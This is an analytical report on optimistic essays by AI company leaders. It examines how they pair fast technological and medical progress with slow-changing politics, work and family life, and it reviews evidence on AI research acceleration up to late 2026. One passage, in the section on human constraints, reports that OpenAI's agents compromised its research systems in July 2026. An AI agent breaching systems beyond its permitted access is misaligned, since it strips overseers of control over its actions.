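# Fast technology and slow society in optimistic essays about AI

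## The pattern and where it appears

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what advanced AI could do for the world if everything went right, much of it about medicine. Amodei guesses that within five to ten years of AI becoming capable enough, researchers could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years (though he concedes that it may be too soon to confirm the doubling). Yet he closes the section on the brain by suggesting that the world may "not be visibly different on the outside".

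Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, drew a similar picture in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wondered whether by 2035 humanity might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonize space the next. He also expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

In this report, "the split" means the picture in which science and technology advance very fast while politics, law, culture and family life keep changing at their usual pace. Neither Amodei nor Altman defends it as a thesis, and both qualify it. Amodei's remark about how the world looks from the outside concerns the effects of better psychiatry, and later in the essay he predicts that the present economic system will stop making sense in the long run. He gives governance its own section, but he calls his ideas there somewhat vague and has much less confidence in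 them than in the medical ones. Right after his line about lakes, Altman says that in other important ways the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time. The split is therefore mostly a matter of emphasis, and a reader could easily come away with a stronger version of it than either author would endorse.

The pattern matters because people use these essays to judge what to prepare for. When Amodei published a sequel to his 2024 essay in January 2026, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) called the original famous and described the new one as an attempt to provoke public debate. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), published the same day, assessed the sequel's recommendations as possible help for state and federal regulators. Others think such writing deserves less deference. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out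 that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive advised everyone on how the race should go.

Old-age pensions show why the answer matters. Amodei suggests that if his medical forecast came true, the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health care programs for old age, would radically improve, partly because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change. But if people live to 150 and still retire in their sixties, that ratio gets much worse. It improves only if Congress raises the pension age or people choose to keep working. Amodei also counts on faster productivity growth, which would help in either case. Still, a pension planner who accepts his medical forecast also needs to know what to expect from politics, and Amodei offers very little on that.

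### Powerful AI, and how far AI had come by December 2026

Amodei's forecast period begins with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology and mathematics to writing. It can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology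 and medicine within 5 to 10 years, a result he calls the compressed 21st century.

In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. Parts of his definition now describe real systems. It included the ability to prove unsolved theorems. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

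AI's ability to work unsupervised for long stretches has improved less evenly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A second report with the same title, published on November 18, gave more detail. According to the summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model for users.

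In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still described powerful AI as the likely result if existing trends held for another year or two. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He also repeated that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", now counting from 2026 instead of from the arrival of powerful AI. The prediction of fast technical progress is much less speculative than it was in 2024, at least in software and in mathematics, where a proof needs no clinical trial.

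### Four readings of the split

An author who depicts rapid scientific progress in a familiar society may mean any of four things, and evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

The depiction may be a forecast of what the author expects to happen. Altman, for example, writes that society probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once, and that gradual changes will add up to something big over a few decades. Evidence for such a forecast would include good records of how long legislatures take to respond to new inventions, how many years a technology needs to reach ordinary use, and how slowly attitudes to work or marriage change. Evidence against it would include past cases in which a new technology and a political upheaval arrived together, and any institution that AI has already made act unusually fast. But a forecast needs a speed for both technology and society,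 and these essays give only one. Amodei gives a range of years for biology but no comparable figure for politics in rich countries. Altman's "something big" could mean a modest tax reform or a new constitution.

Sometimes an author assumes that society stays the same only to isolate the effect of something else, much as an economist keeps incomes fixed while working out how a higher price affects demand. Amodei comes close to this when he asks readers to consider how much the world would change "even if biology is the only area" that AI accelerates. His section on governance also opens with a supposition, that all his hopes for health and poverty have already come true. Evidence that politics moves quickly can't refute an assumption of this kind, since the author never claimed otherwise. The assumption can still mislead, however, if dropping it would change the conclusion. If a war interrupted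 research or a government rewrote the rules for clinical trials, and the medical timetable barely changed, then holding politics fixed did no harm. There is reason to think the timetable would change more than that, because Amodei's own list of what limits progress includes legal requirements on trials, people's willingness to change their habits and the behavior of governments.

The split between fast technology and slow society can also be a goal. In a footnote, Amodei tells readers who might find his predictions tame that tame is good, because people can handle only so much change at once and the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence. Altman ends with the wish that humanity may pass "uneventfully" through superintelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the 2024 essay as an attempt to set out a dream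 and give people something inspiring to fight for, and people tend to campaign for what they doubt will happen unaided. Whether such a goal is wise depends on how much harm rapid change does, how much harm delay does (to people with curable diseases, for example), and who suffers each, much more than on predictions.

The campaigning began in earnest in 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI if needed (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed, and in his September essay he argued that a slower pace would give both safety work and public deliberation time to keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to limit how fast AI improves itself. In the 2024 footnote, Amodei had thought the pace he was describing was about as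 much as society could take, but by late 2026 he wanted to slow the technology so that society could catch up. This suggests he no longer expected a calm transition by default. Karpf accepts the case for regulation but objects to letting the companies set the pace themselves, and he denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable.

Altman's line that people will still love their families and swim in lakes is a constancy claim, a claim that some human things never change. It is almost certainly true, but it may also be trivial. People loved their families and swam in lakes through the worst years of the twentieth century, including wars and revolutions, so a reader can't infer anything from it about courts, elections or jobs. The claim is still useful as an answer to people who fear that AI will drain life of meaning. Amodei makes a similar argument when he writes that meaning comes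 mostly from human relationships and that most people do not mind being worse than someone else at the things they enjoy. The claim could also prove false. Altman thinks some people will decide to "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces, and if enough of them did, people might even stop swimming in lakes.

Readers can easily shift from one reading to another without noticing. Altman says that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, then mentions families and lakes. That sounds like a comforting forecast, but he supports it only with a list of things that were equally true of every other decade. A reader reassured that people will still swim may also feel reassured that a job or a constitution will survive, though the passage gives no grounds for that.

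### What "slow" can mean

The word "slow" is also ambiguous. A society can be slow to decide, as when a legislature takes years to pass a law. It can be slow to adopt an invention, as when people or firms don't use it even though it is legal and for sale. And it can be slow to change its values, such as what people think they owe their parents or their fellow citizens. A society is often slow in one of these ways and faster in another.

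Amodei observes that individuals tend to adopt most health and consumer technologies eventually, while the technologies that really get stuck, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Cell phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without philanthropic campaigns. A country may therefore adopt phones quickly but take a long time to decide about reactors. The same distinction between adoption and collective decisions reconciles two claims in Altman's essay. He writes that society "adapts quickly" and that most people got used to remarkable AI after some initial shock, but also that the social contract will change only gradually. Getting used to a tool is a form of adoption, whereas changing the terms on which citizens share income and risk takes a collective decision and probably some change in values.

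The same kind of institution can do the same task at different speeds. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. Approval did not ensure that everyone took the vaccines, and elsewhere he worries that people who refuse vaccines might also refuse AI's benefits.

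His June 2026 essay is mostly about how slowly political institutions make decisions. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree, and complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years it can take Congress to act. He grants that legislatures often have good reason to be careful. His complaint has little to do with values, which can change faster or slower than laws. Voters might come to want strict rules for AI within months and wait years for a statute, or Congress might pass an emergency law in a week without changing anyone's mind. The public can also take to a new chatbot in a matter of weeks while Congress remains as slow as ever.

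## What is supposed to speed up: the compressed century

Amodei argues for fast technology much more carefully than for slow society. He thinks the effect of superhuman AI will fall between two extremes. At one, it would solve nearly every scientific and engineering problem within days. At the other, it would add very little, because a shortage of data or social obstacles already set the pace. (He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this second worry seriously, though he doubts that either fully believes it.) He thinks the effect will vary by field, so he needs a way to estimate it for each one.

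### Limiting factors

Amodei's method comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot hardly helps. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, the extra benefit from one more, has fallen close to zero. Amodei wants people to ask the same of intelligence, that is, how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Once intelligence is plentiful, the speed of the task depends on other limiting factors, of which he lists five.

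One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors compound in a chaotic system, so even a huge increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead. Humans also impose limits through laws, habits and the behavior of governments. The last limits are set by physical laws, such as the speed of light.

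Of these factors, only physical laws are absolute. AI might invent a lab-dish test that replaces an experiment on live animals, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit AI heavily at first, but AI to increasingly find ways around them. His timetable depends on how quickly it does so.

### From one discovery a year to ten

In biology, Amodei thinks the main limits are data, the speed of the physical world and complexity, and that human constraints come in later, during clinical trials. Many biologists have concluded from limits like these that AI can only help analyze data that people collect. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He pictures a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants (much as a professor directs graduate students) and invents new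 methods.

Amodei's central empirical claim is that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which is how he arrives at 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

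Amodei gives three reasons to think that intelligence is what's missing. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were often small ones that few people had thought promising, so money alone doesn't explain them.

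This evidence is only suggestive. A scientist's first big discovery also brings funding and talented students, which could explain a second one. Amodei adds that many promising ideas, such as mRNA vaccines, waited years because other scientists wouldn't support them. But that obstacle was social, and a cleverer inventor would not necessarily have persuaded the skeptics any sooner.

Ten times as many discoveries could also produce less than ten times as much progress. If major discoveries account for half of progress and everything else carries on as before, a tenfold increase in discoveries makes overall progress only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei assumes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, so it would speed up too. That is plausible for laboratory work, but less obviously true of treatments that have to pass through hospitals and regulators.

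### Amdahl's law and parallel experiments

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, since too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten. This looks inconsistent, because a thousand years in ten is also a hundredfold speed-up. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, helps to explain why it isn't:

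speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In an imaginary ten-year project, researchers spend six years thinking, building and analyzing, and four years waiting for cells and animals. If AI makes the first part a hundred times faster, six years shrink to about three weeks. The project still takes a little over four years, so the speed-up is just under 2.5, which is the limit however fast the AI is.

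The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work that AI can speed up. Even if AI did that work instantly, the share it can't speed up could be at most 10 percent for a tenfold gain and 1 percent for a hundredfold gain. If AI did its part a hundred times faster rather than instantly, the limit for a tenfold gain would be about 9 percent.

Running experiments in parallel can shorten the waiting. Suppose the four years of waiting consist of eight animal experiments of six months each, run one after another. If researchers can run them in two rounds of four, they wait only one year, and the maximum speed-up rises from 2.5 to 10. Amodei expects AI to help here by getting more information from the first round, so that researchers can use the second to test the key questions. But the laboratory needs four times as many animals at once, and the experiments can't run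 in parallel if each depends on the result of the one before.

Scientists can also run more projects at the same time. Ten projects of ten years each, with staggered starts, produce one discovery a year. If AI shortens each project to four years, they produce 2.5 a year, and forty such projects produce ten. That is the tenfold increase Amodei predicts, although no single project has become ten times shorter. Four hundred projects could even produce a hundred discoveries a year, but the first would still take four years. A thousand years of progress in a decade is therefore at least conceivable, even if a hundred years of progress in one year is impossible.

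All this requires the projects to be independent. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries are. If each one depended on the one before it, only two or three would fit in a decade. Even a tenfold increase in the number of discoveries doesn't mean a patient would wait a tenth as long for a particular cure.

### The argument from research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the think tank Forethought, reach a similar forecast by a different method in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate how fast the world's total research effort would grow and how much growth a "century in a decade" would require, without trying to say which discoveries AI will make.

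Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort, meaning the work of all AI systems doing research, measured in equivalent human researchers, could grow about 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives the 25-fold estimate.

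While AI does only a tiny part of the world's research, even growth like this barely affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, even fivefold annual growth in AI effort would triple total research effort in the first year.

In their model, ten times the progress takes much more than ten times the effort, because research has diminishing returns. Scientists find the easy ideas first, and people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Given both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that companies can no longer train bigger models and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade, enough for more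 than three hundred years of progress at today's rates.

Research also needs laboratories and experiments. To allow for these, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. This allowance is an assumption, but the margin is so large that it could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The exception is if a lack of experiments caps progress, as in Amdahl's law, because no amount of extra thinking can then raise the cap.

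### The bottleneck objection

Economists have good reasons to take such ceilings seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy whose tasks can't easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of spending, and growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones has called these tasks weak links. In research, the weak link might be a slow animal study or a shortage of laboratory space.

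A related objection is that AI may not speed up science before it changes ordinary work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning. An AI that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too. If they are right, AI would already be changing offices and factories by the time it took over laboratories.

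How much the objection matters depends on how well plentiful thinking can make up for scarce experiments. If half of research became a hundred times faster and the other half stayed the same, the overall speedup would depend on how the halves combine. If they are separate fields, averaging their progress gives a speedup of about fiftyfold. If they are inputs to the same work and each can partly replace the other, a standard economic model gives a tenfold speedup. If they are steps that must follow one another, Amdahl's law gives slightly less than twofold.

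MacAskill and Moorhouse rely partly on averaging across fields. They point out that a century's worth of progress could happen with none in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and similar fields advanced enough. But that century would not include the cures Amodei promises, so it would do little for people with cancer.

Their other reply, which is more useful for medicine, is that with so much thinking available, AI researchers could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put enormous effort into designing the rest. There would also be strong reasons to build more equipment, and eventually robots to run it. Overall, they think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

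Faster progress in medicine depends a lot on whether researchers can find quick substitutes for slow measurements. Amodei's most striking forecast, a doubled lifespan, is hard to test because aging takes decades. He suggests that the most important need may be reliable biomarkers, signs in the body that show early whether a treatment is slowing aging. Without them, faster thinking would mostly increase the number of treatments waiting for results.

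### What had sped up by late 2026

The most dramatic speed-ups so far are in mathematics. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a multi-year project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by rewriting it in Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had completed a formal proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard's team had not yet finished, so Claude was more than fifty times as fast. The comparison is imperfect because Claude followed a 1995 account of the proof while Buzzard was formalizing a more modern one, as he explained on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

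Mathematics is the easy case because most of Amodei's limiting factors don't apply. A proof needs no cells, animals, new measurements or regulatory approval, and a program can check it. But checking can still take time if nobody has formalized the argument. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

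Software is nearly as favorable, since a computer can test new code immediately. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, double the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

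OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of agents' work, because as AI takes over more of the research, the tasks it does worst take up more of people's time and become the new bottlenecks. The company also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease. This is the same weak-link objection, made here by a company that would benefit if it were wrong.

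The best estimate of overall acceleration comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

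Doubling the rate of progress probably required researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, which faster researchers don't supply. To double the overall rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test those algorithms. If labor and experiments matter equally, the required speedup in labor is the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, similarly argues that the Manhattan Project's physicists at Los Alamos would not have had the atomic bomb in half the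 time if they had thought twice as fast.

These numbers fit two very different futures. If twelvefold faster labor doubles progress, Amdahl's law implies that AI can't speed up about 45 percent of the work, and that progress can never become more than about 2.2 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR describes a similar ceiling for programming, where faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Cotra's model has no such ceiling, because extra labor can always partly make up for missing experiments, though with diminishing returns. METR found nothing obvious that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which favors Cotra's model. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects hardware and the checking of results to become the constraints instead.

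Cotra also warns that the gains could compound as better AI produces still better AI, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei wrote that AI probably would help build more powerful AI, but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit the effect on the rest of science.

None of these measurements is about biology. A doubling in AI research, where experiments run on computers, suggests that a tenfold gain in medicine may be hard to achieve. But it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which starts only when powerful AI arrives.

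### Constraints from humans

Even AI research sometimes has to wait for people to make rules. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research systems, it did no reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In August it restricted where researchers could run its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent, but about 85 percent of that reduction was redirected to other models.

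Amodei expects something similar in medicine. He says that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner, but he thinks AI could help improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. It might also improve the science enough to make human trials less necessary. Only this last change depends on science alone. To reform trials, a legislature or regulator has to change its rules, and a new jurisdiction needs a government willing to allow it.

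Amodei lists constraints from humans alongside slow-growing cells and missing data, so in his framework the speed of medical progress depends partly on how fast politics moves. His estimate of five to ten years already includes a guess that existing institutions will allow rapid progress or will change in time.

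## What the chief executives wrote about politics, work and family

Amodei's medical timetable depends on institutions keeping up, but he says much less about their speed than about the speed of biology, and the other chief executives say even less. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) looked ahead to "massive prosperity" and possibly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. He published *Three Observations* in February 2025 and *The Gentle Singularity* that June. In July, Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement of about a page. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) quotes a *Guardian* interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. All four men expected technology to move very fast. Their views on society compare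 as follows.

| Source | Technology | Politics and law | Work and family | Reason for society's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence perhaps in "a few thousand days" | No speed | Most jobs change more slowly than people think | None |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | A long fight for democracy, but perhaps a renaissance in 5 to 10 years | Human work keeps its value for a while; no speed for family | Human constraints; comparative advantage |
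| *Three Observations* | Cost of AI falls tenfold a year | No speed, but perhaps early intervention | Mostly the same in 2025, huge changes later | The world never changes all at once |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Perhaps a decade of research in a year or a month | New social contract over a few decades | Whole classes of jobs disappear; love of family stays | People adapt, and care about other people |
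| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Superintelligence "in sight" | No speed, but a decisive decade | More time for creating and connecting | A 200-year trend |
| Hassabis, in Crouse | Perhaps ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution | No speed | No speed | People are adaptable, given time |

"No speed" in the table means the author left the subject out, not that he predicted slow change. Readers who imagine today's government in the background have added it themselves without noticing.

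### Politics and law

Altman comes closest to politics in *The Intelligence Age*, where he warns that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight wars over and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy is to produce more chips and energy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, people could in theory have anything else. He mentions good governance, which includes most of what a political scientist would want to discuss, only as a further condition in a parenthesis.

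The lawyer Ralph Losey raises this objection in *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, an otherwise friendly commentary. Altman lists fixing the climate among AI's coming triumphs, but Losey argues that climate change is a problem of governance and resources as much as of technology. If removing carbon from the air became cheaper, for instance, governments would still argue about who pays for it. Losey also thinks that earlier technologies arrived gradually enough for society to cope, and that AI could overwhelm existing systems. Altman may disagree, or he may have left politics out to keep the essay short. The essay doesn't make clear whether he is predicting that politics won't prevent these gains or only assuming it.

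He says more in *Three Observations*, where he writes that public policy and collective opinion matter a lot, and that OpenAI launches products early and often partly to give society and technology time to "co-evolve". On this view, the company partly controls how fast society adapts, because people can react only to AI they have seen. He also thinks the balance of power between capital and labor could easily go wrong, and that this may require early intervention. Presumably he means that income would shift from workers to the owners of the machines. One of his ideas is to give everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use.

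But in the same essay he says the cost of AI falls about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over a four-year presidential term. He doesn't say how early is early enough, or what would make a legislature act before the harm was obvious. Co-evolution is OpenAI's goal. The other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance, which would change politics a great deal.

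OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society will have time to adapt and conventional policy should work. OpenAI puts AI of roughly 2025's ability in this group and wants little new regulation of it. In the second, superintelligence will develop and spread faster than anything humanity has seen, and if society can't adapt in the usual way, typical regulation probably can't do much either. OpenAI would then expect to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Society also changes more slowly than technology in this second view, but that is no reassurance, because companies and officials have to work around slow politics. OpenAI doesn't choose between the two views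 for future AI.

Zuckerberg thinks the rest of the 2020s will probably determine whether superintelligence becomes a tool for personal empowerment or a force that replaces large parts of society. That left less than four and a half years when he wrote, and he doesn't say who would decide or mention any law, court or election that might. He wants Meta to put the technology in everyone's hands, unlike unnamed competitors who, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole. This goal is convenient for Meta, which already has billions of users.

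Amodei is the only one of the four who discusses politics at length in these texts, and he is the least reassuring about it. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy and peace the way he expects it to favor health. Democracies, unlike cancer researchers, face opponents with AI of their own, and AI also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He thinks the triumph of liberal democracy may not even be likely. He recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalize China, and that people at first expected the internet to favor democracy.

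His plan starts with a coalition of democracies, which would take the lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its opponents found it better to join than to compete. Uncensored AI might then give dissidents in dictatorships the skills of an organizer like Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. In democracies, AI might help judges be more impartial and help citizens claim benefits they are entitled to.

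In Amodei's account, some political change would have to be fast. The democracies would need their lead by the time powerful AI existed, which he thought in October 2024 could be as early as 2026, so the coalition might have had only a year or two to form. Inside dictatorships, he expects a long struggle. Yet near the end of the essay he lists a renaissance of liberal democracy, along with the defeat of most diseases, among the things that might happen within 5 to 10 years. As forecasts, the long struggle and the renaissance within a decade are hard to reconcile. They make more sense as a goal, and Amodei says repeatedly that people will have to fight for it.

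### Getting the benefits to poor countries

Amodei's clearest numbers for society are about the developing world. His rough forecast is that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He also suggests a goal, that people in developing countries should by then be healthier than people in rich countries are today, and he describes economic growth of 20 percent a year in those countries as a dream scenario. A reader who skims the passage could easily mistake the goal and the dream scenario for predictions.

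He is less confident here than in biology because intelligence alone can't deliver a medicine. Officials may be corrupt, and patients may distrust a treatment that works. Part of his answer is to look for treatments that require less of people. Doctors have to treat malaria every time someone catches it, whereas a vaccine that works after one dose requires only one visit. A gene drive, which is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, could even eliminate the mosquitoes that carry the disease without anyone having to reach each patient.

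Releasing a gene drive would replace millions of individual decisions with one or a few collective ones, the kind that Amodei blames for holding up nuclear power. The release would also affect neighboring countries, since mosquitoes cross borders. Amodei can cite the eradication of smallpox in the 1970s as proof that a centrally planned campaign can succeed, but it doesn't show that governments would agree on the next one within a few years.

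For rich countries, he relies on politics more directly. He expects citizens to demand access to treatments that improve their lives so much, and he thinks democratic institutions are responsive and capable enough to provide it. He therefore expects politics to respond to new medicine reasonably fast, though he adds that this isn't certain.

### Work

Altman's most direct forecast of slow change is about jobs. In *The Intelligence Age*, he expects AI to change labor markets significantly in the coming years, but most jobs to change "more slowly than most people think". He gives no reason for this. He adds that people have an innate desire to create and to be useful, which might explain why they would find new things to do, but not how long that would take. Similarly, he points out that nobody today wants to be a lamplighter and that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable,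 but he leaves out the years in which electric light was putting lamplighters out of work.

Over the next year he put more weight on disruption. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said that "eventually" the whole economy would transform. By August, as Fortune (2025) reported, he thought some classes of jobs would "totally go away", though he expected young people to adapt best. In *The Gentle Singularity* he adds that the world will be getting richer so quickly that people will be able to seriously consider policies they never could before. In this passage fast technology loosens up politics, although considering a policy is a long way from passing it. eWeek's *Sam Altman* reports that at OpenAI's 2025 developer conference he expected the social contract to change significantly. That is compatible with his June prediction of gradual change over a few decades. (By 2026, as eWeek's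 *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* notes, he was again playing down the disruption.)

Amodei, unlike Altman, explains why human work might last for a while. As long as AI is better at only 90 percent of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10 percent and become far more productive, which he expects to raise pay and create new jobs. Suppose that the remaining 10 percent takes a tenth of the time, so that each worker can do ten times as much as before. Nobody loses work if customers want ten times as much, but if they want only twice as much, employers need a fifth of the workers. Amodei's argument therefore depends on demand growing a lot, which is likely in only some industries.

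He argues that even an AI that was better at everything might leave some work for people, if it was expensive to run or if the work was physical. He thinks the human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. But in the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic setup will no longer work. He doesn't say when, and it could happen within the same 5 to 10 years as his medical predictions. By 2025 he was warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Fore (2025), *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*.

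It is even less clear what would replace the present setup. Amodei mentions a large universal basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of the solution. Another possibility he raises is a capitalist economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, using some judgment ultimately derived from human values. He says his section on work and meaning is short because he lacks clear answers, and that people tend to settle questions about how to organize society only over time, through many separate decisions. This is a reason not to make a forecast, and it doesn't imply that little will change. As evidence that civilization can manage such shifts, he cites the moves from hunting to farming, farming to feudalism, and feudalism to industry, which took centuries or longer.

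Zuckerberg also extrapolates from a long trend. He points out that 90 percent of people were farmers two hundred years ago, and that technology has since freed much of humanity for other pursuits. He expects the trend to continue, with people spending less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. But he also expects superintelligence to accelerate progress, and a change that took two centuries is weak evidence of how people would handle a similar one in a decade.

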